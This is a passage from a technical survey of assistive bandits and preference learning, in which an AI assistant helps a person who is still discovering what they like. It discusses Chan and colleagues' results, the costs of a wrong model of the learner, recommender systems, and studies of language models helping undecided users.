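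The proof has three steps. First, each dish arrives infinitely often, so the diner's averages converge to the true ones. Second, the diner then proposes the best dish most often, and eventually that dish has the most proposals overall. This step seems to require that the best dish's lead in probability does not shrink to zero. Third, the set-aside visits become a vanishing share of the total, so average regret per visit falls to zero and the pair is consistent. If the assistant sets aside visits 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it explores on 100 of the first 10,000 visits and 1,000 of the first million.

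The assistant does not need to know how noisy the diner is, but it may need a very long time. The earlier diner gets 6 from curry and 5 from soup but confidently expects only 3 from the curry, with σ₀ = 0.2 and σᵣ = 1. If they always propose the dish with the higher estimate, they would never try the curry without help. This assistant alternates the two dishes on the set-aside visits. The diner needs about 51 curries to change their mind, which takes until roughly visit 10,400. By then they have proposed soup over 10,000 times, so curry does not become the most frequent proposal until about visit 20,800. An assistant that counted only recent proposals would switch much sooner.

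Serving 51 curries in a row would be quicker still, but the assistant doesn't know that the diner is mistaken. If the curry really were worth 3, those meals would add 102 to the diner's regret, and the diner would learn nothing new from them.

### Win-stay-lose-shift as a code

Counting a diner's proposals does not work if the diner follows a win-stay-lose-shift rule. Suppose the better of two dishes pleases the diner 30 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. When the assistant serves the better dish, the diner asks for the other one next time with probability 0.7. An assistant that follows the most frequent proposal keeps switching between the dishes, and serves the better one only about 60 per cent of the time.

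A win-stay-lose-shift diner asks for the dish they were just served if they liked it, and for a different one if they didn't. Before each choice, the assistant can therefore infer the result of every earlier meal from the diner's requests, and can use whatever strategy would be optimal for a learner who saw the rewards. This argument is the whole proof of Chan and colleagues' result that, with yes-or-no rewards, a win-stay-lose-shift person and a suitable assistant can achieve the lowest regret possible in an ordinary bandit task.

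The difference can be large. If one dish pleases a diner 80 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, a diner who uses win-stay-lose-shift without help eats the worse dish on about 29 per cent of visits, for a regret of 86 over a thousand visits. The Lai–Robbins formula gives a regret of only about 9, though it strictly applies only in the very long run.

The table shows five visits by one diner. The assistant starts with no information about either dish and estimates each dish's chance of pleasing the diner from the successes and failures it has inferred.

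| Visit | Diner proposes | What this reveals | Estimates for soup and curry | Assistant serves | Meal, known only to the diner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soup | Nothing | 1/2, 1/2 | Soup | Good |
| 2 | Soup | Meal 1 was good | 2/3, 1/2 | Soup | Good |
| 3 | Soup | Meal 2 was good | 3/4, 1/2 | Soup | Bad |
| 4 | Curry | Meal 3 was bad | 3/5, 1/2 | Soup | Good |
| 5 | Soup | Meal 4 was good | 2/3, 1/2 | Soup | Bad |

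On the fourth visit the diner asks for curry, but the assistant brings soup because, with two meals left, starting with soup yields 1.2 good meals on average, compared with 1.13 for starting with curry. If enough visits remained, the assistant would do better to try the curry. On the fifth visit the diner asks for soup again because the soup they got last time was good. The code works only if the diner reacts to the dish they were given rather than the one they asked for. The result of the fifth meal stays hidden, but no decision depends on it.

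The diner's requests can help the assistant even if the diner doesn't want the food they name. Chan and colleagues also describe a purely communicative learner, who proposes one fixed arm after a reward and another after no reward. A diner who said "soup" after every good meal and "curry" after every bad one, whatever they had eaten, would help the assistant just as much, although this would be a very poor way to choose meals without an assistant.

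Both codes depend on rewards being yes or no. If enjoyment comes in degrees, "stay" might mean only that the meal was good enough, so the assistant can't tell a decent soup from a superb one. With four dishes on the menu, a single proposal can distinguish at most four grades of enjoyment.

### How much the proposals must reveal

Chan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every learner and every assistant. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. If the assistant serves an inferior dish on visit t with probability at most f(t), then the diner's proposals up to that visit must contain at least

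(1 − f(t)) · log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which of the N dishes is best. The proof uses Fano's inequality, which states that nobody can guess the right answer often unless their evidence removes most of the uncertainty about it. With four equally likely candidates there are 2 bits of uncertainty, so an assistant that is wrong at most 10 per cent of the time needs at least 0.8 bits from the diner.

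The formula is looser than necessary because it rounds one term in Fano's inequality up to a whole bit. Without the rounding, this example requires 1.37 bits. With only two dishes and the same error rate, the rounded formula gives a negative number and so sets no requirement, while the exact one requires 0.53 bits.

The quality of the dishes affects the diner's proposals only through the meals the diner has eaten, so the proposals can't contain more information about the best dish than those meals did. An assistant that always serves its current best guess may therefore fail even if the diner communicates perfectly, because neither of them learns enough about the other dishes.

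### Assistants trained in simulation

These results show that a good assistant exists in certain cases, but not how to find one for a given learner. Finding one is hard because the assistant has to reason about what the person currently believes as well as what is true. Suppose a diner has eaten 50 meals, divided as evenly as possible among four dishes, and each meal either pleased the diner or didn't. The assistant knows how often it served each dish but not how often each one pleased. It would need to track the probability of all 33,124 possible combinations of these unknown counts.

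Chan and colleagues avoided this calculation by training a recurrent neural network as the assistant. In each round, the network takes as input the last arm it pulled and the person's new proposal, and outputs a probability for each arm. The researchers trained it on simulated games with a known type of learner, using a policy-gradient method, which raises the probability of choices that led to more reward. The training procedure used the simulated rewards, but the network never received them as input. Training took 100 steps of 5,000 games each.

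All games had four arms, 50 rounds, yes-or-no rewards and uniform priors. The table shows how much assistance increased the total reward when the network had trained with the right type of learner. The researchers averaged regret over 100,000 games.

| Person | Change in reward over 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 |
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 |
| Noisily optimal | +1.46 |
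| Thompson sampling | +0.60 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 |

For scale, pulling arms at random would give an average regret of 15 in such a game. The win-stay-lose-shift learner's regret fell from about 7.25 to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner, which used the Gittins index. The noisily optimal chooser's random errors should add about 1.5 to its regret over the 50 rounds, so the assistant removed almost all of that loss.

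The Gittins player's loss shows that the training was imperfect, since an assistant that copied this player would have changed nothing. Chan and colleagues attribute the loss to their approximate method. The shortfall of at least 0.71 is larger than the gain for Thompson sampling, so a better assistant might help the Thompson sampling learner much more than this one did.

The researchers then measured how much the first five proposals revealed about the best arm and compared this with the pair's regret. The learners included several versions of epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling that differed in how random they were. The correlation was −0.82, so pairs tended to have less regret when the person's proposals were more informative. Most of the learners were variants of these two rules, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it would be across unrelated learners. Among the variants of each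 rule, however, the less random ones tended to be easier to help.

This may be because a learner on their own needs some randomness, or some curiosity, to avoid getting stuck on the first decent dish, while a learner with an assistant can leave the exploring to it. The assistant can only learn how the food tasted from the diner's proposals, so randomness in those proposals mostly hides what the diner has learned.

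### When the person's own choices take effect

In the basic assistive bandit, the diner can signal that the soup was bad by asking for curry, without having to eat it. Chan and colleagues also simulated two arrangements in which the diner gets what they choose. In turn-taking, the person and the assistant alternate pulling arms. In the pre-emptive version, the assistant decides each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person pull one.

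Assistance still reduced regret for the epsilon-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift and UCL learners in both arrangements. But win-stay-lose-shift lost much of its appeal, because diners now have to eat whatever they order as a signal. A diner who reports a bad soup by ordering something else gives up the soup, even if it is still the best dish on the menu.

In the pre-emptive version, the trained assistants explored, observed and then exploited. They first served all the dishes about equally often, to give the person a good idea of each. They then let the person choose for a while, and finally served the dish they judged to be the person's favourite. In an example game with a noisily optimal person, the assistant skipped the first stage because that person had nothing to learn.

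This pattern favours people with good memories. Suppose the assistant serves each of four dishes five times and then steps back. An epsilon-greedy diner with ε = 0.1 orders the dish with the best record with probability 0.925, so that order reflects the results of all 20 meals. A win-stay-lose-shift diner's order depends only on the twentieth meal, so the assistant learns nothing from it about the other 19.

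*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) derives a similar strategy for a recommender system. The system suggests one item at a time, and the user accepts or rejects it. Only accepted items give the user a reward, which is hidden from the system. The user keeps a confidence interval for each item and rejects an item only if its entire interval lies below another item's.

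An early rejection is unreliable, because a user with little experience may have had bad luck with a good item. The system therefore first builds up the user's experience. It recommends an item until the user rejects it, moves on to the next, and tries all the items again once the user has rejected each of them. After enough acceptances, it treats rejections as reliable and drops an item the first time the user rejects it.

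To find the best item with an error probability of at most δ, a system that learns through a standard type of user needs a number of recommendations roughly proportional to 1/δ. If it could observe the rewards directly, the number would grow only like log(1/δ). Reducing δ from 5 to 0.5 per cent multiplies 1/δ by ten, but log(1/δ) by less than two. Yao and colleagues prove that no other method can do substantially better with this kind of user.

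In their simulations with five items and a target of 99 per cent, the method found the best item on all 1,000 menus, after 940 recommendations on average. An established algorithm that assumes the user's responses do not change with experience averaged 1,153 recommendations and found the best item only 95.9 per cent of the time.

### Whether a worse learner is easier to help

Chan and colleagues call it surprising that a person who learns better alone does not necessarily do better with an assistant. In their simulations, the win-stay-lose-shift learner had a regret of 3.5 with an assistant, against about 3.9 for the Gittins player, who was much better alone. Much of this difference comes from imperfect training of the assistant. With a perfect assistant, the Gittins player's regret would be no higher than the 3.2 it had alone, which is already close to the optimum, so the two pairs should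 have nearly equal regret.

The theoretical result is more convincing. A win-stay-lose-shift learner's regret, when working alone, grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but with the right assistant the pair does as well as anyone could who started out knowing equally little. No learner whose proposals don't reveal all the rewards can guarantee a better result. The assistant benefits from the clear signal in the learner's proposals, not from bad learning itself. Someone who proposes dishes at random is an even worse learner, and the assistant can infer nothing from their proposals.

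The signal is also less clear if people make mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues described about half their participants as following win-stay-lose-shift, but only with some probability on each choice. Suppose there are two dishes and a diner departs from the rule 10 per cent of the time. Each proposal then conveys at most 0.53 bits about the last meal, compared with 1 bit without errors, so the assistant needs roughly twice as many meals to learn as much. The assistant also has to know that the diner follows this rule, which it could safely assume in the simulations because the researchers had programmed the diner.

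A slow learner is harder to help if the assistant relies on the person's opinions. In a later model by the same team, Yao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, the system offers two items at a time and sees only which one the user picks. The user judges items by their similarity to ones they have tried, and may seek out or avoid uncertain ones. The system's regret after T rounds grows roughly like

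T^(1/2 + γ)

where γ is close to 0 for a user who learns efficiently and approaches 1/2 for one who hardly learns at all or explores very erratically. Over 10,000 rounds, this factor is about 250 for γ = 0.1 and about 4,000 for γ = 0.4. If the user's estimates never converge, the regret is proportional to T.

The paper also describes how the user and the system can reinforce each other's errors. If the system mostly recommends one kind of item, the user learns little about the rest and may turn down an excellent item because they underrate it. The system then takes the refusal as evidence against the item. The assistant of a win-stay-lose-shift diner avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the diner's opinion of which dish is best. It uses each proposal only as evidence of whether the last meal was good, and works out the best dish from that evidence itself.

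People could also adapt to the assistant. Chan, Critch and Dragan suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate what they want, since this can make their preferences easier to infer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how a person and an assistant can develop a code together. In its model, the person knows what they want in each round, and the assistant sees only the person's action and the resulting reward. Some of that reward comes directly from the person's action, so the most informative action may not be the most useful one.

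They design learning rules for both sides, in which the person rarely changes their way of signalling and the assistant adapts quickly when they do. Over T rounds, the pair's regret grows roughly like T^(3/4), measured against about 63 per cent of the reward from the best fixed code. This lower target is necessary because reliably beating 63 per cent would require solving a problem that computer scientists believe is intractable. If the two sides agree at the start on how sequences of the person's actions map to the assistant's behaviour, the rate improves to T^(1/2). Over 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and T^(1/2) is 100. An agreed code therefore helps a great deal even when the person already knows what they want, but the proof does not cover someone who is still learning what they want, or an assistant that sees no rewards.

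### Chan's reassessment

Lawrence Chan looked back on the assistive bandit in a 2026 blog post, *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later*. The project started in 2017 as a response to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (also known as the theory of assistance games), in which a person and a robot both try to maximise a reward function that only the person knows. Chan and his colleagues thought it odd to assume that people know their own reward function. One of his examples is durian, a fruit that people either love or hate, and it is hard for them to predict which before they taste it.

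Chan's verdict is mostly negative. He thinks nobody in AI safety has really built on the paper, and that assistance games never became popular because they were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory. By 2022, the usual way to train AI systems on human preferences was to fit a reward model to people's judgements and then train the system to score well on it. No person acts alongside the system during this process, which doesn't explicitly account for people's uncertainty about what they want.

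Chan is also ambivalent about the choice of bandit tasks. The project originally covered learning in general, and the team narrowed it after reviewers of an early version complained about its scope and asked for theorems. This made the proofs easier, but he now thinks it removed most of what had been interesting.

His judgement of assistance games may be too harsh in view of recent work. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies them to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, where most earlier studies had about ten or fewer, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have since developed algorithms with guarantees. But in both cases the person knows the goal from the start, so neither contradicts his view that the idea of a learning person attracted little interest in the field. Outside the field, Yao and colleagues have studied a closely related problem in recommender systems. There is also at least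 one direct extension, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), in which the assistant can see how variable each arm's rewards are and must learn how much the person values each possible reward.

In the original paper, Chan and colleagues listed two main limitations. The rewards never depend on circumstances, such as whether the diner is hungry. All the learners were simple programs, so the simulations don't show how much an assistant could help a real person who is discovering their own tastes.

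## Assistance built on a wrong model of the learner

The assistants in the previous section mostly had the right model of the person they served, but in practice an assistant has to guess how someone chooses. The assistant also decides what the person experiences, so a wrong guess can stop them from learning. Their later requests may then seem to confirm the guess.

### When counting requests goes wrong for good

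The simplest assistant is a waiter who always serves the dish the diner has asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the waiter and diner together are consistent if the diner asks for the best dish more often than any other (Proposition 3). The best dish eventually leads the count, and from then on the waiter serves it on every visit.

The same waiter can fail forever if the diner is still learning (Proposition 4). The proof uses a menu with one dish of known value and one of unknown value, and a greedy diner, who always asks for the dish with the better record. Once the waiter and the diner both choose the known dish on the same visit, neither ever switches. The diner gets no new evidence about the other dish, so they keep asking for the known one and adding to its lead in the count. This happens with positive probability, so the average loss per visit does not fall to zero.

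A greedy diner can get stuck even without a waiter, so this result alone does not show that the waiter does harm. The harm is clearer with a diner who makes occasional random errors. Suppose the diner knows that soup is always worth 0.5 to them. A new curry is worth 1 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, so it averages 0.8. The diner asks for the curry first. After that, they ask for the dish with the better record 95 per cent of the time and the other dish 5 per cent of the time. The waiter breaks ties in favour of the latest request.

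The pair can get stuck on the soup as follows.

1. The first curry is bad, which has a probability of 0.2.
2. The diner asks for soup on the next two visits, with a probability of 0.95². The first request ties the count at one each, so the waiter brings soup. The second puts soup ahead.
3. From then on, each request raises the soup's lead by one with probability 0.95 or lowers it by one with probability 0.05. The waiter brings curry again only if the lead returns to zero. Starting from a lead of one, the chance that it ever does is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, so the lead lasts for ever with probability 18/19.

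Multiplying these gives 0.2 × 0.95² × 18/19 ≈ 0.171, so in at least 17 per cent of cases the diner never gets a second curry. They lose 0.3 on average with each bowl of soup, so the expected long-run loss is at least 0.171 × 0.3 ≈ 0.051 per visit. Without the waiter, the diner would order a curry by mistake about once in twenty visits. They would eventually discover that they like it, and would then lose only 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 per visit by ordering soup in error.

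The waiter more than triples the loss because it overrules exactly those requests that would have corrected the diner's mistake. If the diner made no errors, the waiter would do no harm. An error-free diner who stays with the curry whenever the records are equal gives it up for good with probability 1/4 when alone. The waiter can only reduce that probability, because it sometimes keeps serving curry for a few visits after the diner has turned against it.

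The waiter cannot notice the problem, because it sees no rewards and, on 95 per cent of visits, the diner asks for the dish it was already going to bring. The example also shows how little Proposition 3 guarantees. When alone, this diner ends up asking for the best dish most of the time, as the proposition requires, but with the waiter in charge they may never do so, because their requests depend on what the waiter has served.

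### What each wrong assumption costs

Chan and colleagues also used simulations to measure the harm from wrong models. They paired each of the six assistants from the previous section with all six kinds of person. The table shows how much the assistant changed the person's total reward. The last row, calculated from their figures, averages the results for the five learners, excluding the noisily optimal chooser.

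| Actual person | Assumed noisily optimal | Assumed epsilon-greedy | Assumed win-stay-lose-shift | Assumed Thompson sampling | Assumed UCL | Assumed Gittins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | −3.95 | +2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | −1.97 | +0.94 | +3.75 | +0.80 | +0.10 | −2.21 |
| Thompson sampling | −0.19 | +0.33 | +0.66 | +0.60 | +0.44 | −1.53 |
| UCL | +1.28 | +1.76 | −1.19 | +2.51 | +2.43 | +0.74 |
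| Gittins index | −1.50 | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 |
| Noisily optimal | +1.46 | +0.24 | +1.17 | +1.24 | +1.28 | −3.09 |
| Average of the five learners | −1.27 | +0.81 | +0.47 | +0.19 | −0.02 | −0.76 |

Of the wrong assumptions about the learner, assuming that they already know the best arm reduced reward the most on average. It lowered the epsilon-greedy person's reward by 3.95 and the win-stay-lose-shift person's by 1.97, although both gained with the right assistant. Training an assistant for someone who already knows the best arm does not reward it for helping them explore. In Chan and colleagues' other two arrangements, where the person's own choices take effect, assuming noisy optimality also left almost every learner worse off than having no assistant.

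People usually did better with an assistant that assumed the wrong learning model than with one that assumed noisy optimality. This was true in 16 of the 20 mismatched pairs (five learners, with four wrong models each). In three of the four exceptions, the assistant assumed a Gittins learner when the person was a win-stay-lose-shift, Thompson sampling or UCL learner. In the fourth, the assistant assumed win-stay-lose-shift when the person was a UCL learner.

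The assistant did less damage, but it improved on the person's unaided result in only 9 of those 20 pairs, and the average change across all 20 was −0.24. Only the assistant that correctly modelled the epsilon-greedy person helped them.

Small differences in the table mean little, because the training was imperfect. In three rows a wrong model beats the right one, which could not happen if every assistant were optimal. If we ignore differences of 0.71 or less, the amount the Gittins player lost with the right assistant, the wrong learning models still beat the noisily optimal assumption in 11 pairs and lose to it in 2.

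### The exception for the UCL learner

Assuming noisy optimality helped the UCL learner by 1.28 rewards. This exception provides little evidence about people, even though UCL is the only one of the five policies that Chan and colleagues describe as a model of human behaviour.

With a softmax temperature of 4 and rewards of 0 or 1, this learner chooses almost at random, which is why its choices were so uninformative in the inverse bandit problem. An assistant can do better than such a person by pooling many requests and sticking with whichever arm comes out ahead, even if its reasons are wrong.

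Reverdy and colleagues also used a temperature of 4 for one of their simulated learners. But their best arms paid about 60 points, so the equivalent on a scale from 0 to 1 would be about 0.07. At that temperature, an arm that led the other three by half a point would be almost certain to win. (Some programs use an inverse temperature, which multiplies the scores. If the 4 were one of these, the leading arm would have a probability of 71 per cent, and the result would be harder to dismiss.)

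### Why some wrong models transfer

The assistant trained for an epsilon-greedy person helped all the learners except the Gittins player, whom no assistant helped. The assistant trained for the Gittins player helped only the UCL learner. Chan and colleagues call the first result intriguing but explain neither.

One possible reason is that each partner needs different help from its assistant. An epsilon-greedy person may abandon a good arm after one bad result, so their assistant has to arrange for more exploration. It can also treat each request as a fairly reliable sign of which arm has the best record so far. The same is roughly true of Thompson sampling and UCL learners, and even a win-stay-lose-shift person repeats good arms more often than bad ones. The Gittins player already explores well, so an assistant trained with that player has little to add and gets no practice at compensating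 for poor exploration.

Another difference is noise. The epsilon-greedy person picks a random arm on a tenth of rounds, so their assistant has to handle requests that carry no information. The Gittins player's requests all follow exactly from the results so far. An assistant trained on them may infer too much from a random request. It may also meet sequences of requests that were absent from training, and a neural network's response to those can be arbitrary. This would explain why the noisily optimal chooser lost 3.09 rewards with the Gittins assistant, despite asking for the best arm almost every time.

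Training an assistant with a Gittins player who makes random errors on a tenth of rounds would help separate these explanations. If that assistant transferred much better, noise would be the main reason, and if not, lack of practice at exploring would be more likely.

### When correcting a bias backfires

Correcting for a person's bias may not help, even when the model of that bias is right. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* simulates a person who explores by upper confidence bounds but perceives rewards according to cumulative prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge gambles. To this person, a gain x feels like √x, a loss feels twice as intense as an equal gain, and small probabilities seem larger than they are.

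For example, suppose one dish is always worth 4, and another is worth 16 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The second is worth 6.4 on average. But leaving aside the distortion of probabilities, if the person feels each value as its square root, the first dish feels like √4 = 2 and the second like 0.4 × √16 = 1.6, so the person prefers the first.

The assistant sees which category of reward each arm produced, such as "good" or "excellent", but not what the category is worth. It looks for values that would explain the person's choices under the bias, reverses the bias, and picks the arm with the highest corrected average. The researchers told the assistant the exact strength of the bias and ran 300 games of 300 rounds on each of two bandits with two arms.

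| Which arm is better | Unbiased learner | Biased person alone | Biased person with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risky one | 100.44 | 81.98 | 84.12 |
| The safe one | 155.94 | 161.41 | 159.18 |

When the risky arm was better, the assistant closed about 12 per cent of the gap between the biased person and the unbiased learner, but the improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.058). All three players faced the same sequences of rewards, so a test comparing them game by game might have given a clearer answer. When the safe arm was better, the bias happened to help, and the assistant significantly reduced the person's reward (p = 0.012).

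The loss in the second case is small, and an assistant that does not know in advance which arm is better can hardly avoid it. A more basic problem is whether the assistant should correct the bias at all. The simulation uses average reward to measure what the person really wants, but a diner who prefers a reliable dish to a gamble may dislike bad meals more than they enjoy excellent ones. An assistant that treats this preference as a mistake will bring them food they do not want.

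### Advising people in a bandit task

All the people described so far were simulated. Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, recruited 52 people online to play slot machines with and without advice. Each game lasted 30 pulls and had six machines that paid between 0 and 4 points. On every pull, the person first said which machine they would choose, then saw an agent's suggestion, and then chose freely. The agent saw the rewards too, unlike the assistant in an assistive bandit, but it could not overrule the person.

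Every participant played alone and with each of four agents, in varying order. Two of the agents were epsilon-greedy, with ε set to 0.1 and 0.9. The third used upper confidence bounds. The fourth was a "horizon-aware" version of the third, which multiplied the exploration bonus by a factor that fell from 1 to 0 over the game, so it became greedy towards the end.

Playing alone, people had an average regret of 23, about the same as the upper-confidence-bound agent (23) and the horizon-aware one (22). The epsilon-greedy agents did much worse, at 36 and 40. Only the horizon-aware agent's advice improved people's results, and people with that advice also did better than the agent did alone.

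An agent's own skill was otherwise a poor guide to how much it helped. The two best agents were one point apart when acting alone but six points apart when advising people. Acting alone, the 0.1-greedy agent did 13 points worse than the upper-confidence-bound agent, yet people did 2 points better with it, a difference that was not significant. Pandya and colleagues describe the six-point difference as significant, but the comparisons they list establish only that people did worse with the 0.9-greedy agent than with the horizon-aware and 0.1-greedy agents.

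People rarely followed the advice at once, switching to the suggested machine about 4 per cent of the time, or roughly once per game. But the advice seemed to affect their later choices. Pandya and colleagues worked out what the horizon-aware agent would have suggested to people playing alone, and found that they took 5.4 pulls on average to choose each suggested machine. When people could see the suggestions, the delay fell to less than 2 pulls. For the 0.1-greedy agent, the delay was about 2.5 pulls whether or not people saw the suggestions.

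An assistant that expects people to take its advice immediately therefore has the wrong model of them. It might choose which machine to suggest based on the likely reward from the current pull, even though the suggestion mainly affects which machines the person tries over the next few pulls. It would also misjudge its influence if it counted only the suggestions people accepted immediately.

Pandya and colleagues argue that people do best with an agent that explores as they do. They sorted participants by hand into 21 who explored early and then settled down, like the horizon-aware agent, and 31 who kept exploring at a steady rate, like the 0.1-greedy agent. In the first group, 57 per cent scored best with the horizon-aware agent, and the group's average regret with it was only 16. In the second group, 39 per cent scored best with the 0.1-greedy agent and 16 per cent with the horizon-aware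 one.

The evidence for the second group is weak. The 39 per cent is 12 of the 31 people, and with four agents, about 8 would have their best score with any given agent by chance. A person's best score out of four short games also depends heavily on luck. This group's average regret was about the same with both agents, because those who did better with the horizon-aware agent did so by a larger margin.

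Participants' opinions did not reveal which agents were skilled, either. Participants gave the upper-confidence-bound and 0.1-greedy agents the same average trust score, 4.2, despite the 13-point difference between them, although Pandya and colleagues write that people's ratings followed how well each agent did alone.

### Teaching people how a robot moves

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, tried to learn how people learn, instead of assuming a rule. They describe a person by a set of beliefs θ, for example about how a robot responds to commands, and a function f that updates those beliefs after each observation:

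new θ = f(first θ, everything the person has seen and done)

The researchers represent f with a neural network and train it to make people's observed actions as probable as possible, assuming that people act optimally, with some noise, given their beliefs at the time. The robot then plans its movements using f as part of its model of the world, so it can account for how a movement will change the person's beliefs.

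In simulations, they compared this robot with one that ignored the fact that people learn. In one task, the person wanted to put an object in one of three trays, but only one tray had room. The robot knew which, and it controlled half of each movement. The robot that modelled learning pushed hard at the start, which changed the person's mind, and then needed to push less. The robot that ignored learning pushed too weakly to change the person's mind. After working against the person for a while, it gave up and followed their commands, even though it knew which tray had room.

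For the test with people, Tian and colleagues fitted the network to 12 participants learning to steer a robot arm with hand gestures. Ten others then steered an arm that drifted in one direction. Each used one arm without any teaching and another, with a different drift, that was designed to teach them. They had three attempts of about a minute with each arm. The teaching arm exaggerated its drift at first, so that people noticed it sooner.

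People's commands were closer to optimal with the teaching arm (F(1, 19) = 12.94, p = 0.001), but they did not feel they performed better (p = 0.689) or understood the arm better (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions were too short for people to notice a difference. Participants may also have merely been reacting to the exaggerated drift. The researchers measured commands while the arm was still intervening and do not report a test with the teaching switched off, which would show whether people had learned anything lasting.

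This is encouraging evidence that a model fitted to a few people can help others, although all 22 participants had technical backgrounds and the task was narrow. It is less relevant to tastes, because the robot had a correct model of how the arm moved, and this determined which beliefs to teach. A waiter does not know whether a diner would like the curry, and a waiter who acts as if they know may teach the diner a preference that fits the waiter's model.

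### Language models and undecided users

Chatbots and shopping assistants are also usually built on the assumption that users know what they want but have left some of it out. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), for example, starts with a detailed description of an image, deletes some of the details, and rewards the assistant for recovering them from a simulated user. The theory of assistance games relies on a similar assumption. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let a person's preferences change from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before the interaction begins. They prove fundamental limits on learning to assist when preferences can react to earlier rounds, as the opinions of someone trying dishes do.

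Several studies from 2026 drop the assumption that users already know what they want. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) divides a product's features into three kinds. People can state a preference about price when asked. They may need examples before they know which neckline they like, and an explanation before they can choose between two unfamiliar fabrics.

In a test of this, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They then stated a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples, and in 75 per cent after an explanation. These figures count any answer as a preference, but someone who has just seen three examples may name one out of politeness. The figures also do not show whether people would have been happy with the sweater.

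Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark with simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a target item but is aware of only a few of its features. A language model talks to the shopper for up to five turns and recommends five items, and the shopper picks one using only the preferences they have formed by then. None of the five language models led shoppers to the target item more than 56 per cent of the time in any domain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3 per cent when it received all the preferences at the start, but 27.6 per cent when it had to help shoppers form them.

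Difficulty in searching does not explain that drop. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0 per cent of the time when simulated shoppers could answer any question about their preferences, but only 27.7 per cent when some preferences required examples or explanations. It asked a typical shopper nine questions, and it used a fifth of its questions just to confirm something the shopper had already said. No model explained technical features, so shoppers never formed the preferences that depended on those explanations. When the researchers replaced the models' descriptions of example items with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36 to 46 per cent.

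The benchmark makes the task easier than real life in some ways. A simulated shopper forms a preference after a single suitable mention and never forgets or changes it. There is also always one right item, so the shoppers discover preferences that the researchers have already fixed, much as a learner in a bandit task discovers fixed average rewards. *AcCoRD* (2026), another benchmark, includes users who discover a preference only when the assistant shows them the option, users who have a firm preference but didn't mention it, and users who are flexible about some of their wishes.

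Training can improve how a model treats undecided users. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) represents a user's wishes as a tree, from vague to specific. A user may at first know only that they want a poem about an animal. When a draft mentions a dog, they realise that they want a pet, and only then that they want a cat. The researchers trained two small language models for creative writing, technical writing and drawing, rewarding them for each wish they helped a simulated user discover and penalising overlong replies. Compared with the best alternative, the trained models helped users discover about 10 per cent more and shortened conversations by 32 per cent.

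Instructions alone had mixed effects. When the researchers told the two original models to help users discover what they wanted, one offered concrete options, and its discovery score for creative writing rose from 35.2 to 39.0 per cent. The other mainly asked questions that the simulated users could not answer, and its score for drawing fell from 45.6 to 40.0 per cent.

These scores come from the same kind of simulated user that the models trained with, so they partly measure how well the models learned the simulator's rules. Kim and colleagues' study of 75 people is better evidence. On writing tasks, people were more satisfied with the trained model and finished sooner. But satisfaction at the end of a conversation doesn't show that regret is low, because a user who sees one attractive option early may settle for it and be pleased, like the diner who never gets a second curry. Kim and colleagues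 acknowledge that when people have no initial direction, the assistant has more influence over what they come to want, and their model leaves this case out.

### Guarding against a wrong model

An assistant that does not know how someone learns can consider several models and give more weight to those that predict the person's requests. The cross-table from Chan and colleagues roughly indicates how much this might help. If the five learners are equally common, the best single assistant, trained for the epsilon-greedy person, gains 0.81 rewards over 50 rounds. An assistant that always knew which learner it had would gain 1.64. An assistant trained well on the whole mixture should fall between the two.

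An assistant can tell the models apart more easily if it decides what the person gets. Suppose a waiter serves four dishes once each, and after each one the diner asks for the same dish on the next visit. A noisily optimal chooser with ε = 0.1, whose requests do not depend on what the waiter served last, would make these four requests with probability 0.925 × 0.025³, or about 1 in 69,000. If the diner follows win-stay-lose-shift and each dish is as likely to please as not, the probability is 1 in 16. The requests are therefore more than 4,000 times as likely under win-stay-lose-shift. An observer who only watched would have to wait for the diner to try all four dishes.

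A mixture of models may not help if none of them fits the person. The epsilon-greedy person lost reward with every wrong assistant, so a mixture without the epsilon-greedy model might well have harmed them too. Adding random errors to every model is an easy precaution, because it makes every request possible under each model and the assistant is then less likely to draw a drastic conclusion from one odd choice.

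Estimating the learning rule from data avoids listing candidate rules, but it needs many examples of people learning. Tian and colleagues used one average model for everyone and note that individuals may learn differently. They also warn that if people have a bias the method does not allow for, such as planning only a short way ahead, the network will compensate by distorting its estimate of how they learn, and the robot may then influence them in unintended ways. In the diner's case, nobody else observes how much they enjoyed a meal. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies, because a flexible enough network can explain the same requests with many combinations of tastes and learning rules.

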